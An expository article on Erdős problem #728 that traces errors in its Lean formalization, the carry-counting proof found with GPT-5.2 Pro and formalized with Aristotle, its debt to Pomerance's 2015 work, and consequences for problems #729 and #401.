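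The same characters can stand for different operations in different places. Inside the factorial, `a + b - n` is subtraction of natural numbers. In an inequality such as `C * Real.log n < a + b - n`, Lean would first convert `a`, `b` and `n` to real numbers, and the result could be negative. The statement of #728 avoids this by writing the window clauses with sums on both sides, so its only subtraction is in the factorial. Firsching and colleagues give a smaller example, the equation `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`. Replacing `sorry` with either the rational number 1 or the natural number 0 makes the equation true, because Lean uses both sides to determine the type and division of natural numbers rounds down.

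Such slips are common. Firsching and colleagues classified 291 misformalizations that contributors had fixed in the collection. In 103 of them, the writer had overlooked how Lean represents a type or an operation, for example that the natural numbers include 0 and that subtraction on them stops at 0. Another 140 misrepresented the informal text, for instance with a wrong quantifier or a missing hypothesis.

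### The older statement

The collection's first statement of #728 had neither of these faults, according to the same classification. Firsching and colleagues list it as the only one of the 291 whose source contained a mathematical error. They print it beside its replacement, with a warning that they edited such comparisons for presentation. Apart from the answer wrapper, it was:

```lean
∀ (ε C : ℝ) (hε : 0 < ε) (hC : 0 < C), ∃ a b n : ℕ,
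  0 < n ∧ ε * n < a ∧ ε * n < b ∧
  Nat.factorial a * Nat.factorial b ∣
    Nat.factorial n * Nat.factorial (a + b - n) ∧
  a + b > n + C * Real.log n
```

Here ε and C can be any positive numbers, and the gap has no upper limit. The clause `0 < n` excludes n = 0 but still allows n = 1, which causes the same problem. Since log 1 is 0, the last clause becomes a + b > 1 whatever C is. If b = a + 1, the divisibility clause requires (2a)!/(a! (a + 1)!) to be a whole number. It always is, because it is a Catalan number, which counts the ways to arrange a pairs of brackets correctly. Any whole number a larger than ε therefore works. For example, if ε = 3 and C = 1000, we can take a = 4, b = 5 and n = 1. Then 4! 5! is 2,880, 8! is 40,320, and the quotient is 14. The older statement is therefore a true theorem with a proof of a few lines.

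The older statement also explains why the AlphaProof team's trivial solution is so elaborate. The obvious example a = b = n fails when ε is 1 or more, because a and b must then be larger than n, so a prover working on the older statement had to find solutions with a and b above any given multiple of n. The team's family, with a = n + w + 1 and an enormous b, has this property once w is at least εn. This is one of the two conditions on w in the website's remarks. Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on the whole collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and the family very probably came from such a run.

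The replacement made two necessary changes. It added the upper end of the window, which makes the statement hard to prove, and restricted ε to small values, which makes it true. Without the restriction on ε, the case ε = 1 and C′ = 2 would have refuted the theorem. Both a and b would be above n, so the gap would be above n too, but the window would require it to be below 2 log n, which is always less than n.

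Firsching and colleagues attribute both omissions to the informal source. That fits the 1975 paper, which gives no range for ε and no upper limit, but it fits the website less well. By 16 January 2026, the website took ε and C to be "sufficiently small" and asked for infinitely many triples. The older Lean statement includes neither condition. Bloom may have added them to the website after someone wrote the Lean statement. If not, the translator left them out, and the omissions did not come entirely from the source.

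The date of the replacement matters because, if the proof already existed, someone could have written the new statement to fit it. Firsching and colleagues link the change to pull request #1421 (a pull request is a proposed change to a shared repository) but give neither its date nor its author. Moritz Firsching took part in the website's discussion of #728, so at least one of the collection's maintainers was familiar with the problem.

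The number #1421 gives a rough date, because GitHub, which hosts the collection, numbers issues and pull requests in order. A contributor opened pull request #1921 on 28 January 2026, and vibecodermcswaggins and Firsching (2026) discussed it in the Lean community's chat that day. Google DeepMind had released the collection in May 2025, so the numbers had risen by about seven or eight a day on average. At that pace, #1421 dates from late November 2025, or from December if activity was increasing. If it came after Barreto's first announcement on 4 January, the repository would have gained about 500 issues and pull requests in 24 days, nearly three times the average rate.

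However, forum participants were still unsure on 4 January which reading Erdős had intended. That is a little surprising if a public collection that some of them helped to run already contained a version with every window. The published comparisons may also combine several changes, so #1421 may not contain the whole new statement. An opening date before January is more likely than not, but the estimate cannot establish when the final wording appeared.

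There is clearer evidence that Aristotle proved the newer statement. Google DeepMind's page has that statement and credits Alexeev with formalizing the result using Aristotle. Sothanaphan's list of the lemmas in Alexeev's file shows that the main theorem is called `erdos_728_fc`, where "fc" presumably stands for Formal Conjectures.

### Tests for a formal statement

The source also lacked the upper limit missing from the older statement, so comparing the two would not have revealed the omission. Google DeepMind's contributors therefore combine human review with tests of what a statement implies. Reviewers experienced in both Lean and the relevant mathematics read every contribution, often using a language model as a second check. The following tests would have caught the older version of #728 or one of the faulty variants above.

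- Prove in Lean that an example checked by hand passes and that a known failure fails. For the divisibility clause of #728, the triples 7, 5, 10 and 8, 4, 10 will do. Firsching and colleagues count 2,144 test statements in the collection, 2,103 of them with proofs there.
- Try 0 and 1 for every natural number, and absurd values for every constant. The older statement fails this test at n = 1.
- Delete one clause at a time and look for an easy solution. If deleting a clause makes no difference, find out which other clause implies it.
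- Put the quantifiers into words in their exact order, and ask of each quantity which others it may depend on.
- Write down the type of every number, and check each subtraction, division and logarithm at the edge of its usual range.
- Derive from the formal statement the facts that the informal question was supposed to include, such as infinitely many triples or an upper bound on a.
- Run an automatic prover on both the statement and its negation before anyone works on it seriously. A quick success in either direction on a supposedly open problem usually means that the statement is wrong. AlphaProof now runs on new submissions before Google DeepMind accepts them.
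- Ask someone who knows the source to read the Lean. Epoch AI took 50 of the 68 statements in its Erdős benchmark from Formal Conjectures and produced those for the other 17 problems by machine, and Bloom, who maintains the informal versions, reviewed the machine-written ones.

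## The argument that had to be formalized

The formal statement requires a triple (a, b, n) in every logarithmic window. In the January proof's triples, b is exactly half of n and a is slightly larger. To show that they exist, the proof uses the digits of one number in many bases at once, and its most advanced tool is an estimate about coin tosses. The account below follows Sothanaphan, who worked from Alexeev's simplified Lean file, so GPT-5.2 Pro may have arranged the steps differently.

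### Two binomial coefficients

Choose whole numbers m and k, and put n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The gap a + b − n is then k, and cancelling factorials gives

(2m)! k! / ((m + k)! m!) = (2m choose m) / (m + k choose k).

The divisibility condition therefore holds exactly when (m + k choose k) divides (2m choose m). For m = 5 and k = 2, the familiar triple a = 7, b = 5, n = 10, the two numbers are 21 and 252 = 12 × 21, so the condition holds. For m = 4 and k = 2, they are 15 and 70, and 15 does not divide 70.

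One whole number divides another when no prime has a larger exponent in the first than in the second. Write vₚ(x) for the exponent of the prime p in x, its p-adic valuation. For factorials, Legendre's formula gives this exponent as

vₚ(m!) = ⌊m/p⌋ + ⌊m/p²⌋ + ⌊m/p³⌋ + …,

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The first term counts the multiples of p up to m, the second counts the multiples of p² once more, and so on. In 10! the prime 2 has exponent 5 + 2 + 1 = 8.

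*Prime-Power Rarefaction and a Density-One Lower Bound for Erdős Problem 400* (2026), which concerns a related question about factorials, uses an equivalent form of the formula, vₚ(m!) = (m − sₚ(m))/(p − 1), where sₚ(m) is the sum of the digits of m in base p. Kummer's theorem of 1852 follows quickly from this form. The exponent of p in (2m choose m) is vₚ((2m)!) − 2vₚ(m!), which equals (2sₚ(m) − sₚ(2m))/(p − 1). When we add m to itself in base p, each carry removes p from one column and adds 1 to the next, which lowers the digit sum by p − 1, so the exponent equals the number of carries.

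The table applies this to both small cases. It lists only the primes that divide (m + 2 choose 2), since the others impose no condition.

| m | Prime p | Exponent of p in (m + 2 choose 2) | m in base p | Carries in m + m | Condition at p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 2 | holds |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 | holds |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 0 | fails |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | holds |

In base 3, doubling 12 gives 101, with a carry out of each column. Doubling 11 gives 22 with no carry, so 3 does not divide 70. The case m = 4 therefore fails, because 15 is divisible by 3 and so cannot divide 70.

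The problem has become a search for a number m whose doubling produces enough carries in every base p at once.

### The interval bound

How many carries are enough depends on the other binomial coefficient, which equals

(m + k choose k) = (m + 1)(m + 2)⋯(m + k) / k!.

Let V be the largest exponent of p in any single one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k. The interval bound is the inequality

vₚ((m + 1)(m + 2)⋯(m + k)) ≤ vₚ(k!) + V.

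The proof counts multiples, as in Legendre's formula. The exponent of p in the product is the number of multiples of p among the k factors, plus the number of multiples of p², and so on up to p^V. Any k consecutive integers include at most ⌊k/pʲ⌋ + 1 multiples of pʲ. The terms ⌊k/pʲ⌋ for j = 1, …, V sum to at most vₚ(k!), and the added 1s sum to V, so the exponent is at most vₚ(k!) + V.

When m = 1200 and k = 10, the even numbers from 1201 to 1210 are 1202, 1204, 1206, 1208 and 1210, which contain 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1 factors of 2, respectively. The total is 8, the same as in 10!, so (1210 choose 10) is odd. The interval bound is less precise here because it allows up to 3 factors of 2 in the binomial coefficient, the number in 1208.

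After division by k!, then, at most V factors of p remain, and it is enough to find an m with

V ≤ number of carries in m + m in base p, for every prime p.

This step lets the gap exceed any fixed multiple of log n. Without the k!, factors of 2 alone would limit k to about 1.44 log m. But k! cancels most of the product, and for p = 2, V is usually close to log k/log 2, so the number of carries required is far smaller than the number available.

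### Primes above 2k

For a prime p greater than 2k, the inequality holds for every m. Suppose pᴶ is the highest power of p that divides any of m + 1, …, m + k, and that it divides m + i. (If J is 0, there is nothing to prove.) Then m is i less than a multiple of pᴶ, so its last J digits in base p are those of pᴶ − i. The final digit is p − i and the others are all p − 1. Since i is at most k, which is less than p/2, each of these digits is more than p/2 and produces a carry when doubled. These are the J carries the inequality requires.

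For example, if k = 2 and m = 23, then m + k = 25 = 5². The number 23 is written as 43 in base 5, and doubling it produces a carry from each digit, so 25 divides (46 choose 23).

The argument does not work for smaller primes because p − i may be less than half of p. In the failed case m = 4, the prime 3 divides 4 + 2, so the last digit of 4 in base 3 is 3 − 2 = 1, which is too small to produce a carry.

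Pomerance, in *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (2015), starts from the same observation with k = 1. If pᴶ divides m + 1, the last J digits of m in base p are all p − 1, and each produces a carry when m is added to itself, even when p = 2. So m + 1 always divides (2m choose m), and the quotient is a Catalan number. Pomerance remarks that this proof "has legs".

### Primes up to 2k

A finite list of small primes remains. Fix a constant c between C and C′, take a large number M, and set k = ⌊c log M⌋. The aim is to find a suitable m between M and 2M.

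Most candidates have far more carries than they need. If c = 1 and log M = 10,000, then k = 10,000 and the small primes run up to 20,000. A number near M has about 14,400 digits in base 2, and about 1,010 even in a base near 20,000. A digit of at least p/2 always causes a carry, with or without a carry from the column to its right. In a large base about half of all digits are that big, so we expect about 500 carries even at the least favourable primes. V is usually 0 or 1 for such primes, because 10,000 consecutive numbers contain at most one multiple of a prime near 20,000.

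The proof has to show that some m behaves normally at all the small primes at once. To do this, it counts the values of m that fail at one or more of these primes, which they can do in two ways.

**Too few carries.** This step uses only the last L digits of m in base p, where L is 0.9 log M/log p rounded down. A digit is large if it is at least p/2. The share of digits that are large is 1/2 for p = 2 and (p − 1)/(2p) for odd p. It is lowest at p = 3, where only the digit 2 is large. Let μ be the expected number of large digits among the last L. We call m bad at p if it has fewer than μ/2 large digits there.

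If the L digits are random, whether each one is large is independent of the others, as with tosses of a slightly biased coin. Let μ be the expected number of large digits. By the Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for such counts, the probability that at most μ/2 digits are large is no more than e^(−μ/8). For example, with 800 tosses of a fair coin, μ is 400, and the probability of 200 heads or fewer is below e⁻⁵⁰, about 2 in 10²².

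The numbers from M to 2M are not random, but their last digits are spread almost evenly. The last L digits of m are its remainder on division by pᴸ, and each remainder occurs at most (M + 1)/pᴸ + 2 times among the M + 1 numbers in the range. Multiplying by the number of bad remainders, which is at most pᴸe^(−μ/8), gives at most

(M + 1)e^(−μ/8) + 2pᴸ

numbers that are bad at p. The factor 0.9 in the definition of L keeps pᴸ below M^0.9, so the second term is negligible. Had we examined every digit of m, pᴸ could have been about as large as M, and the bound would have been useless.

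**One unusually high prime power.** The other danger is that some m + i happens to be divisible by a very high power of p, which makes V large. Sothanaphan calls this a spike. Let J be the largest whole number with pᴶ ≤ k, and let t be 10 log log M rounded up. Among k consecutive integers there is always a multiple of pᴶ, so V is at least J, and m counts as bad if V reaches J + t. For each i from 1 to k, this happens only when m has one particular remainder on division by p^(J+t). The same count of remainders gives at most

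k((M + 1)/p^(J+t) + 2) ≤ (M + 1)p^(1−t) + 2k

bad numbers, where the last step uses p^(J+1) > k.

**Adding up.** There are fewer than 2k primes up to 2k. Even if no number were bad for two reasons at once, the total would be at most

(M + 1) · 2k · e^(−μ/8) + 4kM^0.9 + (M + 1) · 2k · 2^(1−t) + 4k²,

with μ now standing for its smallest value over the small primes. As M grows, k grows only like log M, while μ grows at least like log M/log log M, so e^(−μ/8) shrinks much faster than k grows. The choice of t makes 2^(−t) at most about (log M)^(−6.9), which also outweighs the factor k. Every term is therefore a vanishing fraction of M. For large M the bad numbers cannot fill the range from M to 2M, and at least one good m is left over.

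This kind of addition, known as a union bound, requires no knowledge of how the base-2 digits of m relate to its base-3 digits, which is notoriously hard to control. Ron Graham offered $1,000 to anyone who could decide whether (2m choose m) shares no prime factor with 105 for infinitely many m. By Kummer's theorem, these are the numbers m whose doubling produces no carry in base 3, 5 or 7, such as 10 and 756. Graham's problem requires three rare events to coincide, while #728 only requires that thousands of rare events all fail to happen, which can be proved by adding their frequencies.

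A good m has V < J + t and at least μ/2 carries. To connect the two, the proof uses a threshold inequality,

μ/2 ≥ J + t + 3,

which holds at every small prime once M is large enough, since the left side grows like log M/log log M or faster and the right side only like log log M. So V is smaller than the number of carries at every prime up to 2k, and the earlier argument covers the primes above 2k. Finally, n = 2m lies between 2M and 4M, so log n differs from log M by less than 1.4 and the ratio of k to log n tends to c. The gap therefore ends up between C log n and C′ log n, and larger and larger M supply infinitely many triples.

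### How large M has to be

"Large enough" is very large in this proof. Sothanaphan derives the threshold inequality by replacing μ/2 with a lower bound that works for all small primes,

(1/6) (0.9 log M / log(2c log M) − 1).

For c = 1 and log M = 5,000, this is about 81. The other side can be as large as 101, since J can be as large as 12, t is 86, and there is an extra 3, so the estimate fails. At log M = 10,000, where M has 4,343 digits, the estimate holds because the two sides are about 151 and 109. The union bound is much stronger than needed at that size, and fewer than one number in a trillion between M and 2M is bad.

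A larger constant c delays the guarantee surprisingly little. With c = 100, the estimate still fails at log M = 10,000, where the two sides are about 103 and 115, but it holds at log M = 12,000, where they are about 122 and 117.

Much of the delay comes from combining worst cases from different primes. The estimate uses the share of large digits for p = 3, the number of digits for p near 2k, and the value of J for p = 2. When each prime is checked separately, the threshold inequality already holds for c = 1 at log M = 5,000. It is tightest for primes just below 10,000, where the two sides are about 122 and 89.

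Actual solutions start much earlier still. One is m = 1200, k = 10, which gives a = 1210, b = 1200, n = 2400 and a gap of about 1.28 log n. In lowest terms, 2400!/(1210! 1200!) has denominator 112 = 2⁴ · 7. So 1210! 1200! does not divide 2400!, but it does divide 2400! 10!, because 10! is a multiple of 112.

The same case shows that the proof uses a stronger condition than the theorem needs. In base 7 the number 1200 is 3333, and doubling it produces no carries. One of the ten numbers after it, 1204, is a multiple of 7, so V = 1 and 1200 fails the test V ≤ carries. The divisibility still holds because 10! also contains a factor of 7, which cancels the one in 1204. The stronger condition is enough to prove the theorem, which claims only that infinitely many triples exist, but anyone who tests the argument by computer should expect to find examples with thousands fewer digits than the proof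 predicts.

### Earlier work and the question of novelty

Most of this method was already in print. Aufgabe 557, which Erdős posed in the Swiss journal *Elemente der Mathematik* in 1968, is the source of the logarithmic bound for a! b! dividing n!. According to Sothanaphan, its published solutions include the almost-all result for small gaps that Erdős and colleagues stated without proof in 1975.

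Pomerance's 2015 paper comes closer in method. Its second theorem states that for each fixed k ≥ 1, the single number m + k divides (2m choose m) for almost all m. Pomerance splits the primes at 2k and handles the larger ones with an argument about last digits. For the smaller ones, Pomerance bounds how many m have few carries, using a calculation the paper compares to coin tossing, and how many m have m + k divisible by a high prime power. Pomerance adds that the proof covers the product (m + 1)⋯(m + k), and that k may grow with m, if slowly enough.

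Pomerance's January 2026 note extends the method to #728. The table compares the three arguments, where D is the number of base-p digits.

| | Pomerance (2015) | AI proof | Pomerance (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisor of (2m choose m) | m + k | (m + k choose k) | (m + k choose k) |
| Size of k | fixed, or growing slowly | c log m for any c | up to exp(0.8 √(log m)) |
| Primes above 2k | last digits of m | last digits of m | last digits of m |
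| Carries required at smaller primes | more than D/(5 log D) | half the expected number of large digits | more than D/log D |
| Interval bound | absent | present | present |

The interval bound is the only substantial step missing from the 2015 paper, and it is the step that makes large constants possible. Its proof takes a few lines. Pomerance's slightly neater version sets aside the number m + i divisible by the highest power of p. For each power pʲ that divides this number, at most ⌊k/pʲ⌋ of the remaining k − 1 numbers are multiples of pʲ.

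The 2026 note gets larger gaps by requiring fewer carries. The AI proof requires half the expected number of large digits, although V is so small that far fewer carries would do. If we require only a tiny fraction of the digits to be large, the chance of failure at p drops to roughly 2^(−D), the chance that almost no digit is large. We add up these chances over at most about 2k primes, and for the largest of them D is about log m/log k. The sum stays small as long as k · 2^(−log m/log k) does, which requires (log k)² < log 2 · log m. This gives Pomerance's limit of √(log 2) for the constant in the exponent.

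Sothanaphan later reached the same constant from the AI proof. The refinement, worked out with ChatGPT, counts carries that the original proof ignores. When p is odd, the middle digit (p − 1)/2 produces a carry only if one arrives from the right, so the simple count of large digits leaves it out. Including these carries, by treating the sequence of columns as a random process with two states, "carry" and "no carry", gives an average carry frequency of one half for every prime. Sothanaphan also argues heuristically, without proof, that the constant may be the true limit for almost all m. For larger k, one expects to find a prime slightly above k that divides (m + k choose k) but at which doubling m produces no carry.

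Other recent work on these coefficients concerns numbers that produce few carries when doubled, which the proof of #728 has to avoid. To make progress on Graham's problem, Croot, Mousavi and Schmidt (2022) showed in *On a conjecture of Graham on the p-divisibility of central binomial coefficients* that, for any fixed number of sufficiently large primes, there are infinitely many m for which doubling produces very few carries in all of those bases.

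KoishiChan's search found no earlier solution of #728, but it did not settle how new the method was. On 5 March 2026, Tao edited his posts on the AI results to note that their methods had turned out to be very similar to those of Pomerance's earlier paper, and that Pomerance's new note also solves #728. He maintained that the AI solution was the first to address the problem explicitly. Pomerance's note has since appeared in the journal *Integers*, according to the reference list of *A Resolution of Erdős Problem 731 under Dyadic Regularity* (2026).

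Both parts of Tao's assessment seem right. The theorem was new, in that nobody is known to have previously stated or proved it for every C. The method was mostly Pomerance's, and a specialist given the corrected question would probably have found the missing step quickly. Pomerance's reply of 11 January supports this, although by then he knew that a proof existed. GPT-5.2 Pro may also have met the 2015 paper in its training data, in which case its contribution was to recognize that a known technique applied and to supply the interval bound. The argument's familiarity makes it easier to formalize, since it needs only digit counts, elementary inequalities and one standard probability estimate.

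### Problems #729 and #401

The proof produces many more carries than #728 requires, and the extra carries are enough to solve two related problems. Sothanaphan's general theorem states that for almost all m, the exponent of p in (2m choose m) exceeds its exponent in (m + k choose k) by at least a constant times log m/log p, for every prime p up to 2k. The theorem covers all k up to exp(c₁√(log m)) for some positive constant c₁. For primes above 2k, the difference between the exponents is at least 0.

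Problem #729, the companion question from 1975, drops the factor k! but lets small primes remain in the denominator of n!/(a! b!). Prime Reboot's *Problem #729* sums up the question as whether the logarithmic bound fails once one ignores those primes, and the same triples show that it does. Removing k! loses at most k/(p − 1) factors of p, which is about c log m/(p − 1). The surplus is a constant times log m/log p. Since p − 1 grows faster than log p, the surplus makes up for the loss at every prime above a threshold that depends on c but not on m.

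With Sothanaphan's sharper constants, the surplus is nearly (1/2) log m/log p, so a prime p can remain in the denominator only if (p − 1)/log p is at most about 2c. This leaves 2 and 3 for c = 1, and the primes up to about 1,460 for c = 100. These limits apply to almost all m, but there are exceptions. For m = 1200, for example, the denominator is 112, which is divisible by 7.

Problem #401 is a more precise version of the same question. It allows extra factors of the first r primes 2, 3, …, pᵣ, each with exponent n, and asks for a function f(r) that grows without limit, such that for infinitely many n some a and b satisfy

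a + b > n + f(r) log n and a! b! divides n! · 2ⁿ · 3ⁿ ⋯ pᵣⁿ.

The triples used for #729 also work here. Allowing more primes permits a larger c, so f(r) can grow with r. The only new condition is that each small prime can be missing at most n factors, and by Legendre's formula each is missing at most a constant times log n.

Like #728, this problem was ambiguous when it reached the website. According to Prime Reboot's *Problem #401*, the original text by Erdős and Graham leaves open whether the property should hold for infinitely many n or for all large n, and the website chose the first reading after comparing the problem with #728 and #729. The property does not hold for all large n. Sothanaphan, using ChatGPT, found that if q is the first prime not on the list and n is one less than a power of q, the divisibility forces a + b to be at most n + 2q, however large n is. One such n is 2400,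 which is 7⁴ − 1. Its base-7 digits are all 6 and those of 1200 are all 3, so doubling 1200 produced no carry and left the 7 in the denominator.

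## Translating the argument into Lean with Aristotle

Sothanaphan's English version of the argument for #728 has fourteen lemmas, and the whole proof of the first is the word "Immediate". Lean does not accept such a proof, so formalizing the argument requires filling in the missing steps, and Barreto used Aristotle to do this.

### How Aristotle finds a proof

Harmonic's technical report, *Aristotle* (2025), describes the version of the system that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. That version combined a program that searches for Lean proofs with a series of language-model queries that plan them. It had a separate solver for plane geometry, which #728 does not need.

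The search program takes a block of Lean code and tries to replace every `sorry` in it with a proof. Lean displays the current state: the goals still to prove and the hypotheses available for them. A large language model reads this state, the steps that led to it, and any informal proof the user has supplied, then proposes a few tactics. Lean runs them and returns either an error or a new state. The same model also estimates how promising each state is, and the program uses these estimates to decide where to search next.

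Many tactics split one goal into several. A proof of #728, for instance, has to treat primes above 2k separately from the smaller ones. Proving a goal takes only one successful tactic, but every goal that tactic leaves must also be proved. Aristotle therefore picks the tactic that looks best and then works on the hardest of the resulting goals. In #728 it would start with the small primes, since proving the case for large primes doesn't help if the case for small ones can't be proved.

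Aristotle can also spend part of its effort trying to disprove a goal. Suppose a draft of the #728 proof claimed that the easy argument for large primes works for every prime above k, instead of above 2k. The failed case m = 4, k = 2 refutes this at the prime 3, which lies between k and 2k. Finding such a counterexample ends a search that could otherwise continue until the budget ran out. When Harmonic ran Aristotle on a few chapters of Tao's Lean-based analysis textbook, it found four exercises that were false as written and gave counterexamples.

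Before searching for a Lean proof of a harder theorem, Aristotle asks a language model for an informal proof, then for the same proof rearranged as a sequence of lemmas with very short proofs, and then for Lean statements of the lemmas. Lean checks whether these statements are valid code, and the model corrects any errors Lean reports. The search program then tries to prove the lemmas before the theorem, and can use every lemma it has already proved.

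If the theorem is still unproved at the end of a round, Aristotle marks each lemma as proved or unproved and prompts the model to revise the list, keeping the proved lemmas. The model has to assess whether the strategy was wrong, or right but with steps too large for the search. Aristotle then formalizes the new lemmas and starts another round. At the IMO, Harmonic ran many copies of this process in parallel with a model of over 200 billion parameters. Between attempts, it retrained the model on records of its own searches for the same problem. Sothanaphan's account gives no comparable details for #728.

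Harmonic describes the lemma process as noisy, with gaps in the informal proofs and errors in the formal statements. These mistakes waste time but cannot make the final proof invalid. A false lemma cannot be proved, and a true lemma that differs from the intended one is at worst useless, because the theorem still needs a complete proof from the proved lemmas. Requiring a complete proof does not guard against a mistake in the statement of the theorem itself.

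### What the user supplies

An early post by Harmonic shows a complete prompt for a problem from the 2001 IMO. A comment at the top gives the problem in English under the heading PROBLEM and a proof in English under PROVIDED SOLUTION. The theorem in Lean follows, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Aristotle copied most sentences of the supplied proof into its output as comments and put Lean code for each one underneath. Some steps took a single short tactic, but for one that a person would check by multiplying out two products, Aristotle wrote a command with more than a dozen hints.

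In the same layout, an input for the large primes in #728 could look like this:

```lean
/-
PROBLEM
Let p be a prime greater than 2k. If p^J divides m + i for some i
from 1 to k, then p^J divides the binomial coefficient (2m choose m).
-/
```

PROVIDED SOLUTION
For each j from 1 to J, the remainder of m on division by p^j is p^j - i.
Twice this remainder is at least p^j, because 2i ≤ 2k < p.
So adding m to itself in base p gives at least J carries.
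Kummer's theorem completes the proof.
-/
theorem large_prime (p k m i J : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (hpk : 2 * k < p)
    (hi : 1 ≤ i) (hik : i ≤ k) (h : p ^ J ∣ m + i) :
    p ^ J ∣ Nat.choose (2 * m) m := by
  sorry
```

The hypothesis `1 ≤ i` is easy to forget, because in English it is only part of the phrase "from 1 to k". The values p = 3, k = 1, m = 3, i = 0 and J = 1 satisfy all the other hypotheses, so without `1 ≤ i` the theorem would imply that 3 divides (6 choose 3) = 20.

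A user can also let Aristotle write the Lean theorem. An older version of the client program, which sends users' jobs to Aristotle, had an input type for each option. The tutorial *Part 7. Aristotle prover* submits a geometry problem in plain English with the type `INFORMAL`. Glama's *prove_lean_file*, a third-party tool, uses the type `FORMAL_LEAN` to send a Lean file whose `sorry` placeholders Aristotle should fill. Agent Skills' *Aristotle Lean* lists both kinds of input and the PROVIDED SOLUTION tag among the system's features.

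Writing the Lean statement by hand is much safer for a problem like #728, whose wording was in dispute. Other people can then review the statement before the run, and everyone knows in advance what a successful run will prove. If Aristotle writes the statement, people can only review it afterwards, when they may be tempted to accept it because the proof is already finished. Automatic translation appeals most to people who do not know Lean, who are also the least able to review the statement it produces.

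For the IMO, Harmonic took the safer course and had its staff translate each problem into Lean by hand, which was the only formalization that people did. Harmonic had reason to be careful, because when it revised MiniF2F, a collection of 488 school and contest problems in formal form, it found many incorrect statements, including several that had become trivial or impossible to prove. For training, Harmonic needed too many statements to write by hand, so it built a system to translate them automatically. A few bad statements do little damage in training, but one can invalidate a claim to have solved an open problem.

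Aristotle has since become more independent. Harmonic launched Aristotle Agent in March 2026, and PWS's *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev Touts Autonomous Mathematician as Harmonic Unveils Aristotle Agent* reports that it can work for up to 24 hours without assistance. Harmonic's *Aristotle SDK*, a newer client program, has one command that sends a whole Lean project with an instruction such as "Fill in all sorries" and another that formalizes a mathematical paper. With the second command, Aristotle writes any formal statements the user doesn't supply. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* presents results on proving programs correct, and by October 2026 Harmonic was advertising Aristotle mainly for that purpose.

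### The runs for #728

Sothanaphan writes that the input for the first two runs was "based on" an informal argument from GPT-5.2 Pro, but does not specify whether Barreto submitted the text unchanged or added a formal statement. The main theorem in Alexeev's simplified file is `erdos_728_fc`, so at least the last run probably used the statement from Formal Conjectures.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro cracks an Erdos problem on its own* reports minor errors in the 4 January argument. Sothanaphan does not mention them, so it is hard to tell which steps they affected. Aristotle must have repaired or avoided them, since it produced a complete Lean proof.

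The technical report *Aristotle* gives an example of such a repair from the IMO. One of the system's informal proofs contained the claim that an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers becomes strictly decreasing and must therefore eventually be constant, which is contradictory. The proof confused sequences that always decrease with those that never increase and those that decrease at some point. Aristotle kept the main idea and corrected the logic while formalizing it. After a repair like this, the theorem is certain, but the informal proof may still be wrong.

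Alexeev's run on 6 January started from a finished Lean proof. Sothanaphan does not list the changes, but calls the output "a new proof", which suggests the run did more than tidy the old one. Harmonic's system already tidies proofs after every successful search by removing unnecessary steps and applying the suggestions of Lean's style checker.

The simplified proof still contains an unnecessary step. Aristotle first proved a count of how often given remainders occur between M and 2M, then used it to derive a second lemma about proportions, `lemma_mod_uniform`. Sothanaphan found that the count is enough and uses it directly in the English proof. The threshold inequality, μ/2 ≥ J + t + 3, is also stronger than necessary. Since V is less than J + t, the argument works without the 3.

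Sothanaphan doesn't give the length of the file or how long any run took, but the dates show that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together took less than two days on the second proof. Judging by the folder where Alexeev keeps the file, the Lean version was 4.24.0.

*Aristotle's waitlist is gone* (Sharpe, 2026) reported on a few simple tasks on 10 January, just after Harmonic had opened Aristotle to everyone. Sharpe, who has little experience with Lean, found Aristotle faster at filling in each `sorry` but thought that its scripts "aren't very nice-looking" and said their length could be improved.

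A formalization can be far longer than the proof it starts from. Epoch AI describes an 18-page AI proof of another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem nobody had formalized. The proof of #728 didn't have this problem because the one classical theorem at its centre, Kummer's, was already in Mathlib.

### Four steps in English and in Lean

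Sothanaphan lists which parts of the Lean file correspond to which lemmas in the English version. The table shows four of them.

| Step | Proof in English | Main names in the Lean file |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation reduction | one line | `lemma_val_reduction` |
| Primes above 2k | two paragraphs | `lemma_p_gt_2k`, `lemma_forced_carries_largep` |
| Chernoff bound | one line that cites the standard inequality | `lemma_chernoff_inequality`, `lemma_chernoff_binomial`, `lemma_exp_sum_X_p`, `lemma_markov_exp` |
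| Existence of a good m | about a page of estimates | `lemma_good_m_exists_any_c`, with separate lemmas for the sums of bad numbers |

**The valuation reduction.** This step moves the factor k! to the other side of an inequality. Let v, f and W be the exponents of p in (m + k choose k), in k! and in the product (m + 1)⋯(m + k), and let κ be the number of carries. Since the binomial coefficient times k! equals the product, v + f = W. So v ≤ κ holds exactly when W ≤ κ + f. Lean can do the second half of this automatically:

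```lean
example (v f W κ : ℕ) (h : v + f = W) : v ≤ κ ↔ W ≤ κ + f := by omega
```

The equation v + f = W takes more work. It depends on the rule that exponents add when numbers multiply, which in Mathlib has conditions attached:

```lean
example (p x y : ℕ) [Fact p.Prime] (hx : x ≠ 0) (hy : y ≠ 0) :
    padicValNat p (x * y) = padicValNat p x + padicValNat p y :=
  padicValNat.mul hx hy
```

In Mathlib, `padicValNat p x` is the exponent of p in x, and it is defined to be 0 when x = 0. As a result, the rule `padicValNat p (x * y) = padicValNat p x + padicValNat p y` can fail when a factor is 0. For p = 2, x = 0 and y = 2, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. A Lean proof therefore has to establish that (m + k choose k) and k! are not 0, which is obvious to readers of the English version.

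**Primes above 2k.** The English proof looks at the last digits of m in base p and counts carries. Aristotle used Mathlib's version of Kummer's theorem, `padicValNat_choose`, which contains neither digits nor carries. For (2m choose m), this version gives the exponent of p as the number of values of j ≥ 1 for which

pʲ ≤ 2 · (m mod pʲ),

where m mod pʲ is the remainder of m on division by pʲ. The inequality holds exactly when doubling the last j digits of m produces a carry out of them. For m = 23 and p = 5, the remainders for j = 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 23 and 23. Twice these are 6, 46 and 46. The first two reach 5 and 25, but the third is below 125, so the exponent is 2.

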